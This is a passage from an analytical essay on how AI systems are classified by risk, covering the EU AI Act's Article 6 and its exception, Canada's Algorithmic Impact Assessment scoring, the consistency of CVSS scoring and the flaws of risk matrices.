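Measuring severity requires a unit, and money works for lost property but is a poor measure of damage to free expression or democracy. The Commission's impact assessment for the Act concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money. Courts do sometimes assign a monetary value to such harm. An EU court, for example, awarded someone €400 because the Commission had unlawfully sent their personal data to a country outside the EU. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with rights, perhaps on a coarse scale from low to very high. A ranking needs no common unit, but it doesn't show whether one harm is twice or a thousand times as bad as another, so an assessor cannot multiply a harm's rank by its probability.

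Prediction research usually avoids this problem because someone has already decided what counts as failure. Pennsylvania's parole board, for example, counted both technical violations and new crimes as failures. That was also a value judgment, but it let researchers compare every method against the same standard. AI regulators have no equivalent standard for "high-risk".

The most familiar way to combine probability and severity is expected harm. The assessor multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results:

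expected harm = the sum of probability × severity over all possible harms

A severity-first rule instead starts by testing whether the possible harm is bad enough, and uses probability only for the systems that pass. The two rules can produce opposite results, as with these imaginary systems, which can each cause only one kind of harm.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm in a year | 0.3 | 0.00001 |
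| Severity | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected harm | 30 | 10 |
| Class if expected harm must exceed 20 | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Class if severity must first exceed 1,000 | Not high-risk | High-risk if the probability is not negligible |

Both rules are mechanical, and the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the numbers. A thousand systems like A would cause about 300 harms a year, with a total severity of 30,000. A thousand like B would cause an average severity of 10,000 a year, but no harm in 99 years out of 100. Someone who wants to reduce total harm has good reason to regulate A first, while someone who thinks society can absorb 300 small harms but might not recover from a single enormous one has good reason to start with B.

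The expected-harm rule also requires a precise estimate of a tiny probability. If B's true probability were 0.00003, its expected harm would be 30 and it would be high-risk under that rule too. Distinguishing the two probabilities by observation would take several hundred thousand system-years. The severity-first rule can work with a rougher estimate, but it does not classify A as high-risk however often A causes harm. A legislature could classify a system as high-risk if it met either test, but this would mean regulating more systems.

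Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly puts severity first. For example, it bans police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, with some exceptions, however likely harm is in a given case. They read Annex III as a list of uses with severe possible effects, from which Article 6(3) may exempt a system if harm is improbable. The Act contains no formula to confirm this reading. They also think a full assessment has to weigh the benefits of a system's purpose and the costs of regulation, which gives legislators two more quantities to value.

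### Rules and experts without outcome data

Defenders of rules can accept that AI regulators have no outcomes from which to calculate weights, but they reply that experts are just as limited without outcomes, because reliable intuition also needs feedback. Dawes and colleagues ask how many clinical psychologists check their diagnoses against their clients' lives years later. Recht similarly argues that the clinician and the actuary would be equally unable to predict outcomes completely unlike past experience.

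On this view, consistency can still help. Dawes considered how a university might choose the graduate students most likely to achieve "professional self-actualization", a goal that nobody could define well, or measure for at least 20 years. A committee could combine test scores, grades and letters of recommendation, since students who did better on each were very probably more likely to achieve the goal. The exact weights would matter little. Wainer (1976) proved in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that, under very general conditions, equal weights can replace fitted ones with almost no loss of accuracy.

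Defenders of expert judgment answer that a formula built without outcome data only records its designers' opinions. Equal weights work well when the designers choose relevant factors and correctly judge whether each one raises or lowers risk, but with AI this may be uncertain even for an important factor. For example, human review of a system's output should reduce risk, but it may increase it if reviewers approve everything and the provider relies on them to catch mistakes.

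Getting a factor's direction wrong can make a formula much less accurate. Suppose a system's true risk is the sum of four unrelated factors, all measured on the same scale. An equal-weight formula with every direction right has a correlation of 1 with the true risk. With one direction wrong, the correlation falls to 0.5. Leaving that factor out gives 0.87, so an agency that is unsure of a factor's direction may do better to drop it. If the agency keeps the factor and gets the direction wrong, the formula repeats the mistake for every system, and without data on outcomes, nobody may notice.

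The lack of recorded outcomes is a good reason to doubt that a particular formula for classifying AI risk is accurate. The formulas in the meta-analyses outperformed experts at predicting outcomes that had been recorded, which is little evidence for a formula that nobody can test. But an expert's opinion is not better than one fixed in a formula just because the expert can revise it. Showing that the revisions are improvements would require the same missing outcomes.

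The findings on noise apply to AI systems more easily, because a noise audit needs no outcome data. Combining assessors' ratings by a fixed rule should therefore make AI risk classifications more consistent. It may also make them more accurate, but this is less certain, because the evidence that experts are worse at combining facts than at collecting them comes from studies that compared judgments with outcomes. Still, there is no obvious reason why AI specialists would be better at combining facts than psychologists or doctors.

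The original result may apply almost in full to a few kinds of harm. Mengesha and colleagues name vehicle crash filings as a source where analysts can read harm directly. Crashes are also frequent, and a regulator can compare them with the miles driven. The regulator could fit an actuarial rule to robotaxi crashes and test it against experts' forecasts, but would need to recheck the rule whenever a company made a major change to its driving software.

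## How far the EU's list of high-risk uses removes judgment

Crash records may one day support an actuarial rule for robotaxis, but for most AI systems the EU relies on a list that legislators wrote without outcome data. The main advantage such a list can offer is consistency. Two people who apply the classification rules in Article 6 of the AI Act to the same system should put it in the same class. How often they do depends on how much judgment each step requires.

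The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of those steps in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows both the old and new wording.

### The product route

Article 6(1) covers AI in products such as medical devices and gas boilers. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, one of the product-safety laws in Annex I must cover the product, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Someone classifying a system can usually look up the last two conditions. The amendment made the last one more precise by excluding outside assessments that the law requires only because of a risk, such as radio interference, that does not affect health or safety.

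Deciding what counts as a "safety component" takes more thought. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that are used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, performance, quality control and similar functions, but Article 6(1b) reverses the exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

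If a manufacturer adds AI to a gas boiler to save fuel, Article 6(1a) seems to exclude it from being a safety component, because its purpose is better performance. But Article 6(1b) makes it a safety component if a fault in the AI could make the boiler overheat. The answer may depend on whether a separate cut-out would always shut the boiler down first. Almost any component could hurt someone through a long enough chain of failures, and the Act sets no minimum probability, so an engineer has to decide which chains are realistic. The classification is even less clear if a fault could flood the cellar without hurting anyone, because the definition of a safety component mentions property and Article 6(1b) does not.

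The same term appears in Annex III, which lists safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the water supply. A water company that uses AI to run its pumps more cheaply therefore faces the same question as the boiler manufacturer.

The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. AI in a machine can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the duties will come from machinery law, which the Commission must update in time for 2 August 2028.

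### The Annex III route

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of the uses in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Each area has a closed list of uses, so a use that isn't listed is not high-risk under Article 6(2). The employment list covers recruitment and selection, decisions about promotion and dismissal, task allocation, and staff monitoring.

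The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed official reading of this step. The Commission considers only the system's intended purpose here, not how closely people supervise it. In the earlier example of a points score, the ranking tool dropped out of the high-risk class once its provider persuaded the official that recruiters read every application anyway, but that argument has no effect under Annex III.

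Most products will be easy to place, but the edges of the list need interpretation. Annex III includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning human beings and not companies. In the Commission's view:

- A freelancer is a natural person, but a system that scores an unincorporated business using only business data does not evaluate its owner.
- When a bank checks the finances of an owner who is backing a company's loan, the check falls outside the list, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit.

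Someone else might reasonably have decided the second case differently, since the bank is examining a human being's finances.

Sometimes a system's risk class depends on whom its user is acting for. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering acts on its own behalf, so the system is outside the list's law-enforcement area. If a police authority delegated the same work to the firm, it would be acting on behalf of the police, and the system could be on the list.

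Once the Commission publishes an interpretation like these, other people can apply it without repeating the reasoning, because the Commission has already made the judgment. But the guidance takes work to write and read. Annex III is a few pages long, while the draft guidance on it is nearly 150.

The provider defines a system's intended purpose in its own instructions, marketing and technical documents, so it has some scope to keep the system off the list through its choice of wording, although the draft limits this.

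### The four conditions of the exception

A system in an Annex III use can avoid the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm", for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The article also sets four conditions, which the Commission reads as the whole test. On this reading, a system that meets any one of them may be exempt, and the provider does not separately assess whether the risk is significant, as it would under the quoted wording alone.

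The examples in the table come from the draft guidelines and from recital 53 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble.

| Condition | Fits | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Converting scanned visa documents to text and marking exact duplicates | Ranking the documents or labelling some of them "less useful" |
| Improving completed human work | Flagging errors or contradictions in a finished report | Proposing a substantially different decision |
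| Detecting patterns in decisions | Finding anomalies in how a teacher grades | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a type of benefit | Recommending how to decide a particular claim |

Some of these lines are clear. A system that scores or ranks applications does more than a narrow procedural task, and two classifiers who knew what the system did would rarely disagree about that. Other lines require someone to judge a matter of degree, such as when a solution is "substantially different", or when information for an official stops being general background and becomes an evaluation of the case. The Commission adds that providers must read the conditions narrowly and in light of whether the system materially influences the decision, which brings back part of the weighing that the four conditions seemed to replace.

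The condition on detecting patterns allows AI the largest role, since its output may lead someone to change a decision. The original assessment must already be complete, the AI may only compare it with earlier decisions, and a person must carry out a "proper" review before changing anything. According to the Commission, a proper review is meaningful and comprehensive, and takes account of the evidence behind the original decision. An authority could check a manual to see whether a review step exists, but it would probably have to watch people carry out the review to judge whether it is meaningful.

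Keyword search is harder to classify. Recital 53 gives searching as an example of preparatory work, but Annex III gives filtering job applications as an example of a high-risk use. A recruiter who searches 300 CVs for "forklift licence" and reads only the 40 results has both searched and filtered. The Commission can settle a case like this with a published example, but software companies will keep adding features that the examples don't cover.

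The draft is firmer about human review. A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", though the way people work with the system can help to show that its task is narrow or preparatory. In August 2026, the US guidance on federal hiring took the opposite approach and treated an official's independent review as a reason to consider a tool not high-impact. The US approach requires someone to judge how thorough the review is. The EU approach mostly avoids that judgment, but it gives no credit to an employer whose recruiters do check everything.

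### The rule on profiling

A system with a use listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one or more of the four conditions. This rule does not apply to uses outside the annex, so profiling viewers to recommend films does not make a system high-risk.

EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Because processing by an AI system is always automated, the provider has to check only whether the system uses personal data and whether its purpose is to evaluate someone.

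The Commission interprets an evaluation as requiring some prediction, assessment or judgment. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, but using those facts to predict who will do a job well would be. A customs system that assesses the risk of a consignment from its route, contents and payment method does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

The rule can also apply when the system profiles someone other than the person whose case is being decided. The draft describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made them. The tool might otherwise be exempt as one that detects patterns in decisions, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters, even if it never evaluates an applicant. A similar tool that checks completed benefit decisions without evaluating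 the officials can be exempt.

The profiling rule is one of the most mechanical parts of Article 6, because it replaces a judgment about how much influence a system has with a yes-or-no question about what the system does. A provider cannot argue that the profile is only a minor factor in the decision. The rule is also blunt, since a tool that ranks a dozen applications before a small firm reads them all is in the same class as one that ranks 100,000 for a large employer.

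### The job-application tool at each step

Suppose a company sells two versions of the job-application tool, both of which use trained models. One predicts how suitable each applicant is and ranks them. The other converts CVs from a dozen file formats into plain text with a single layout.

| Step | Version that ranks applicants | Version that converts files |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes | Yes, though a converter that followed only fixed instructions might not be |
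| Product route | Does not apply, since the tool is not a product or safety component under Annex I | Does not apply, for the same reason |
| Annex III use | Yes, recruitment | Probably, if the provider sells it for handling job applications |
| Profiling | Yes, it evaluates applicants from personal data | No, it handles personal data but evaluates nobody |
| Article 6(3) exception | Not available | Available, as a narrow procedural task and perhaps also a preparatory one |
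| Class | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Provider's duties under this class | The full high-risk duties | A written assessment and registration |

Most people who followed the steps would reach the same two classes, but they might have more trouble doing so after a few updates to the converter. If it began copying dates and qualifications into separate fields, it would still fit the exception, since recital 53 gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow task. It could probably also flag incomplete applications for applicants to finish. But if it marked some CVs as more relevant, or hid incomplete applications from the recruiter, it would probably lose the exception, and the provider would have to notice that a small software update had changed the class.

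The converter's class also depends on what it is connected to. If the company sold it as the front end of the ranking tool, the Commission would treat the two as a single high-risk system, because their joint output influences who gets the job. A procedural component keeps its exemption only if it is "genuinely separable" and does not feed an output that materially influences an individual decision. Whether a component meets this test may be obvious for two programs from different companies but much less obvious for an AI agent that carries out a series of connected tasks.

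A converter that looks harmless could still do damage if, for example, it lost half the text of any CV with two columns. Recruiters would then reject good applicants because their CVs looked thin, and nobody would know why. None of the four conditions for exemption concerns the error rate, and in the Commission's reading there is no separate risk assessment that could take the fault into account. An authority might argue that such errors materially influence the decision, but the tests in the draft concern the system's task, not how well it performs that task. The Commission accepts that exempt systems may still carry some risk. In this case the list does remove judgment, and a panel that tested the converter on 20 CVs might assess its risk better.

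### Documentation, registration and reclassification

A provider that uses the exception must write down its assessment before putting the system on the market, and give it to a national authority on request. It must also register the system in an EU database.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing this registration duty. Legislators kept it but shortened the form. The European Union deleted two of the nine items in Annex VIII, section B:

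- a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk
- the member states where the system is available.

The provider must still give its contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition it relies on. The preamble describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, and presents the change as a way to cut costs.

The deletion makes the database less useful for checking the provider's judgment. An outsider could see that a company describes its "candidate insight platform" as a preparatory task, and might well be suspicious, but the entry would no longer include the company's reasons. US federal agencies, by contrast, must publish a summary of their justification when they decide that a listed use is not high-impact. The deletion probably saves EU providers little work, because they still have to write the full assessment.

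The duty also does not cover the earlier judgment of whether a system falls under Annex III at all. Article 6(4) applies to providers that accept that their system falls under the annex but consider it not high-risk. A provider that decides its product is not a recruitment tool has nothing to document or register under that paragraph. The authority may then have less information in the case where the provider's interpretation matters most.

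Article 80 lets a national authority reverse a provider's use of the exception. If the authority has "sufficient reason" to think a system is high-risk, it must evaluate the system using the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If it concludes that the system is high-risk, it must require the provider to comply with the high-risk duties and may set a deadline. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But since Article 80 requires authorities to use the guidelines, the guidelines will probably determine the outcome of many cases.

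The provider faces a fine if it fails to comply in time, or if the authority establishes that it chose the lower class to avoid the high-risk duties. Article 80 provides no fine for an honest mistake that the provider corrects by the deadline. This seems fair to a small company that misread a difficult condition. But a company with a plausible argument for the exception also risks little by using it, as long as nobody can show that it meant to avoid the duties.

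Much will depend on what gives an authority "sufficient reason" to act. The authority can search the database, and anyone who suspects an infringement can complain. But a rejected applicant may not know that a particular system handled the application, let alone how its provider classified it. Authorities also have no past cases to learn from, because the classification rules for Annex III do not apply until December 2027.

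### The dispute over the exception

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no exception, so every system in an Annex III use would have been high-risk. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a position that exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Under the European Parliament's position of June 2023, a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. A provider that claimed its system posed no such risk would have to notify an authority, which would have three months to object.

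In September 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations called on the negotiators to remove the exception because it let companies decide for themselves whether the main duties applied to them. The final Act kept the exception but added the four conditions and the rule on profiling. It also replaced the notification Parliament had wanted with registration, so no authority has to look at the provider's reasoning before the system goes on sale.

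Both sides had a reasonable point. Without an exception, the file converter would have faced the same duties as the ranking tool. With a general test of significant risk, providers would have had to make a judgment that even experts struggle with when they lack outcome data. The four conditions are closer to a rule than either "purely accessory" or "significant risk", because they describe tasks. But the provider still decides whether its product fits them, and it has the most to gain from a low risk class.

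Article 6(5) required the European Commission to publish guidelines, with a full list of practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. According to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission did not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

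Patrick Sullivan, of the compliance firm A-LIGN, expects most providers to go wrong on the exception, according to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* (2026). His firm sells help with such problems, so he has an interest in stressing them. Secure Privacy advises companies to keep a written record of their reasoning if their classification contradicts the guidelines, because authorities will start from the Commission's reading. A company that follows this advice can still use its own judgment, but has to explain it.

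The draft narrows the conditions to address the worry about a loophole, and adds examples to address the worry about uncertainty. It keeps the provider's self-assessment, which was the main thing the civil society organisations opposed in 2023.

### Studies of classification under the Act

Two early studies suggest that many AI systems are difficult to classify under the Act. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 systems under the draft law. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as lower-risk, and found the other 40% unclear. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The final Act and the draft guidelines have since added detail, so the unclear share might be smaller today.

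Even 18% is more than the 5–15% of AI systems that the Commission expected to be high-risk. The Commission could still be right, because the 106 systems may not have been typical, and some might meet one of the four conditions that legislators added later.

Asking people how difficult it was to classify systems is not enough to find out whether they did it correctly. They may have misunderstood a question they found easy, or struggled because they noticed a real ambiguity.

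*Tough Decisions?* (Hanif and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurately participants classified cases under the draft law. People without legal training were considerably more accurate, and faster, when they used a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a class. This supports breaking the law into explicit steps. It also implies that many non-lawyers misclassify systems when they have only the legal text, which is a concern because the provider's own staff often do the classifying. Such an experiment can only score answers to cases its designers consider clear, so it is a weak guide to cases on which lawyers disagree.

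These studies compared labels with other labels, so they are evidence about how consistently people can apply the list. None tested whether systems classified as high-risk cause more harm than others, so they don't show whether the list includes the right uses.

### Where judgment re-enters

Article 6 removes some kinds of judgment almost completely. The person classifying a system does not have to estimate the probability of harm, compare the severity of a lost job with that of a wrong diagnosis, or decide how much a tool's accuracy should count in its favour, because legislators made those choices when they wrote the list.

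The list still requires judgment about terms, purposes and facts. An engineer has to decide whether a boiler's fuel-saving software is a "safety component". A provider has to decide whether a converter marketed to every kind of office is also meant for recruitment. An authority may not know that recruiters read only the top ten names, or that the converter feeds a ranking tool made by another company. People with different information about a product will apply the same rule to different facts.

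Small chances of disagreement can add up over several steps. Suppose two classifiers answer five questions about a system and have a 95% chance of agreeing on each one, independently of the others. They will agree on all five only about 77% of the time. They may still assign the same class in many of the other cases, because some answers don't affect the result. For example, a recruitment tool that profiles candidates is high-risk even if the classifiers describe its task differently under Article 6(3).

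The Commission exercises much broader judgment when it changes the list. Under Article 7, it may add uses only within the eight existing areas, and must consider 11 criteria. These include how widely the system is used, how much harm it has already caused, how easily its effects can be reversed, how vulnerable the affected people are and what benefits it brings. The Act gives the criteria no weights. As in structured professional judgment, the Commission works through a fixed checklist and then makes an overall decision. Providers apply that decision as a rule, so any error in it affects every system with the same use.

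Before the duties begin, the Commission could run a noise audit to measure how much inconsistency remains. It would send the same 50 product files to authorities in all 27 member states and count how often their classifications differ. If the authorities disagreed mainly about a few terms, the Commission could add examples to its guidelines. If they disagreed because the files left out important facts, it would have to ask providers for more information, perhaps including the summary of grounds that legislators have just removed from the registration form.

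## Whether points formulas give consistent classes

The EU's list classifies a system mostly by its purpose. A points formula uses many more features, but someone has to enter a value for each one, and two people may enter different values. Canada's federal government uses the closest thing to a complete formula for AI. Before a department uses software to make, or help officials make, decisions about people's benefits, permits or other legal interests, it must fill in an online questionnaire that gives the project a score and a class.

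### How Canada adds up the points

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official guide to the questionnaire, lists 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department takes to manage the risk. The questionnaire's published code, *aia eia js*, includes the points in each answer's name, so "item1-3" is an answer worth three points. The last column of the table comes from an earlier version by the Secretariat, which had 51 risk questions.

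| Area | Risk questions now | Maximum points now | Maximum points in the earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 27 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 42 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 44 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 126 |

The risk points add up to a raw score. The mitigation questions are worth up to 75 points, and a department that earns at least 80% of them has 15% deducted from its raw score. Below 80%, nothing is deducted. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies. The next table shows some of the duties at each level in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

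| Level | Score | Outside experts to consult | Who makes the final decision about a client | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may | No special approval |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system may | No special approval |
| III: high | 51–75% | At least one | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

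From Level II upward, a department must also explain its reasons to anyone it refuses a benefit or service. The government has since amended the directive. A draft of the amendment, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule that a person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV, and proposed that a senior official approve systems at Levels I and II as well.

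A one-point difference in mitigation can therefore change a system's level. Imagine a system that recommends which benefit claims to refuse and has 98 of the 169 risk points, or 58%. If the department has 60 mitigation points, exactly 80% of the maximum, the discount lowers the score to 49.3% and the system is at Level II. With 59 points, just under 79%, the score stays at 58% and the system is at Level III, where a person has to make the final decision on each claim. That one point might depend on whether the team counts an informal conversation as a consultation.

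Because the discount is a percentage of the score, it takes more points off riskier projects. It can move a project from Level IV to Level III if the raw score is between 76% and 88%, but from Level II to Level I only if it is between 26% and about 29%.

Adding up the areas also lets a low score in one offset a high score in another. A system with the maximum score on every question about the decision and its impact, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36% of the total. That would put it in Level II, even though its effects might be very severe, permanent and irreversible. It would need about 26 more points to reach Level III, though most such systems would score some points in other areas. A severity-first rule could put it in a high class based on its possible effects alone.

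### Who chose the weights

The Secretariat bases the questionnaire on best practice and on consultation with public bodies, academics and civil society. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Secretariat set each question's points by judging its importance relative to the others. Neither account describes a comparison between scores and later harm, so although the formula is a mechanical rule, there is no sign that it is an actuarial one.

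Revisions have cut the share of available risk points for questions about the project from 21% to 13%, and raised the share for questions about the system from zero to 10%. The work on equal weights suggests that changes like this need not alter the ranking of projects much, provided the questions are relevant and riskier answers get more points. But the duties depend on cut-offs, so a revision could move a project near a cut-off to a different level even though the project itself had not changed.

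Canada could eventually test the weights by comparing systems' scores with records of how the systems performed, after allowing for the stricter safeguards at higher levels. The 2023 directive required departments to monitor the outcomes of their systems, and the 2024 draft would also require them to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where a person overrode the system.

### Judgment inside the questionnaire

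Many of the questions in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool are factual, such as whether the system uses personal information and who collected the training data. Others require the assessor to judge what the formula is supposed to measure. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), seven questions offer the answers "little to no impact", "moderate impact", "high impact" and "very high impact", which are also the names of the four final levels. One question each covers rights, dignity and privacy, health, economic interests, and the effect of wrongly including or overlooking someone, and two cover the environment.

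If each step on that scale were worth one point, an assessor who chose one step higher on all seven questions would add 7 points, or about 4% of the maximum. This would not change the level of a project in the middle of a level's range, but it would move one with 82 points (49%) to 89 points (53%), from Level II to Level III. Assessors must also explain their ratings in writing, so a reviewer can challenge their reasons.

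An assessor's ignorance can also affect the score. Under the official instructions, assessors who don't know an answer should choose the option with the fewest points. On a risk question, an official who never asked the supplier about a problem can therefore record a lower score than a colleague who asked and found one. On a mitigation question, the same instruction gives the department the least credit.

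Departments publish their completed assessments, but each shows only how one team answered. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for a system that helps manage the workload on benefit claims, shows a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low to reduce the raw score, but 30 points is Level I anyway, whether the maximum is 126 or 169. That level did not require peer review or notice to clients.

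Nobody seems to have published a noise audit of the questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* reports related complaints from a consultation, in which people saw a lack of consistency in how departments reviewed their assessments and whom they consulted. The Secretariat has also written a guide to completing the questionnaire, partly to make the answers more consistent, according to its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Measurements of how far trained people disagree when they feed ratings into a formula have to come from another field.

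### How consistently professionals score software flaws

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, to decide which software flaws to fix first. Its main score runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 are "medium", from 7.0 "high" and from 9.0 "critical". In version 3.1, a person chooses values for eight inputs, and a fixed formula turns them into the score:

- **Attack vector:** whether an attacker can work over a network, only from a neighbouring network, only locally, or only with physical access
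- **Attack complexity:** whether the attack depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control
- **Privileges required:** how much access the attacker needs beforehand
- **User interaction:** whether someone else has to do something, such as open a file
- **Scope:** whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component's own security boundary
- **Confidentiality, integrity and availability:** three separate ratings of the damage to the secrecy of data, to its correctness and to the working of the system.

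These inputs allow 2,592 combinations, and each combination always gives the same score. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether people enter the same combination for the same flaw. They recruited 196 people who used CVSS in their work, with an average of 6.5 years' experience, and asked each to score four flaws from a set of eight. They took the correct values for the inputs under study from the official CVSS documents.

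One flaw let a malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat take over the user's computer. The correct rating for the attack was "local", because the flaw is in a program that opens a file already on the computer. About 60% of participants chose this rating, and the other 40% chose "network", since the file usually arrives by email or from a website. On scope, about 40% incorrectly answered that the damage could spread.

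With the other six inputs at their official values, correct answers to these two give a score of 7.8, which is "high". Wrongly answering "network" raises the score to 8.8, which is still "high", and also getting scope wrong raises it to 9.6, which is "critical". If the two mistakes were independent, about one rater in six would make both.

Scope was the least reliable of the three inputs that the researchers studied closely. For each of the five flaws compared, roughly 60% of participants answered "unchanged" and 40% "changed", although the correct answer was "changed" for two flaws and "unchanged" for three. This suggests that many participants were guessing or gave their usual answer whatever the flaw. On an index where 1 means full agreement, agreement on scope was below 0.1 for each flaw.

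Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again.

| Flaw | People who rated it again | Same severity class | Lower class | Higher class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code stored on a website | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Malicious PDF in Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection on a browser cookie | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 |

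The class changed in 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (43%), and 68% of the participants changed at least one class. They had received no new information about the flaws, so the changes are noise within individual judgment.

These figures probably overstate the noise in everyday use. Wunder and colleagues chose inputs and flaws that practitioners had described as troublesome, and for the repeat ratings they favored the flaws people had disagreed about most. The server and cookie cases are arguably missing precautions rather than flaws, and the rules for scoring those are unclear. Participants also worked alone from short descriptions, whereas more than half always or often have colleagues review their scores at work. But an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, which chose most of its flaws at random, found that 38% of ratings fell in a different severity class from the one in the US government's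 public database.

Participants who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate, and the few who had taken an official course did no better than the rest. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but 30% of participants had never read them. One participant thought a score was too high and changed the attack vector to "physical" to lower it.

### Version 4 and the scoring of AI agents

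FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, published version 4 in November 2023. This version drops the scope metric and has people rate the damage to the flawed system and to other systems separately. It also divides user interaction into passive, such as visiting an infected page, and active, such as clicking through a warning.

Critics had objected that the version 3 formula had no empirical or theoretical justification. For the new score, FIRST instead sorted about 15 million possible combinations of inputs into 270 groups. Experts compared examples from different groups and judged which was more severe, and FIRST used their answers to rank all 270 groups. Experts then helped decide where in that ranking each severity class should begin. A calculator now looks up the group for a set of inputs and adjusts the score slightly for differences within the group.

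Judging which of two flaws is worse is easier than deciding how many points each deserves. Everyone who uses CVSS version 4 also applies the same expert judgments, so those judgments add no noise from one case to the next. But they are opinions about severity, and FIRST did not derive them from records of the damage that flaws had caused. FIRST warns that CVSS measures severity, not risk.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, has built a scoring system for AI agents on top of CVSS. In version 0.5, from 2025, an assessor works out the CVSS version 4 score for a flaw. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features, including autonomy, tool use and memory, and adds up the ten values. The final score is the average of the CVSS score and this total, reduced slightly if there are no known attacks.

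Any disagreement about the CVSS score therefore carries over at half its size, and raters can also disagree about the ten additional ratings. The averaging can also produce odd results. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8, in an agent that scores only 2 for its features, gets 5.9 before any reduction. The flaw would be "critical" in ordinary software, but 5.9 is "medium" on the CVSS scale.

### Arithmetic with ranks

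Even if every assessor agreed on the ratings, adding or multiplying them might put systems in the wrong order. Ratings such as "moderate" and "high" are ordinal, meaning they rank things without measuring the gaps between them, and numbering them 1 to 4 doesn't change that.

Suppose two risks are rated from 1 to 5 for severity and probability. X has a severity of 5 and a probability of 1, and Y has a severity of 3 and a probability of 2. Multiplying the ratings gives 5 for X and 6 for Y, so Y ranks higher. If each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase, this order is wrong, because X's expected harm is ten times Y's. Adding the ratings would give the right order, with 6 for X and 5 for Y. But if the ratings are proportional to the real quantities, Y's expected harm is greater, and the ratings should be multiplied instead. Choosing the right formula therefore requires first deciding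 what each rating means in real units.

Risk matrices have a similar problem. A matrix is a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other, and the cell where they meet gives the class. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can give a higher class to the smaller of two risks. In a simple matrix, both scales run from 0 to 1 and are split into low and high at 0.5. A risk is "low" if both values are low, "medium" if only one is high and "high" if both are high.

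| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Severity | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Class | Low | Medium |
| Expected harm | 0.14 | 0.09 |

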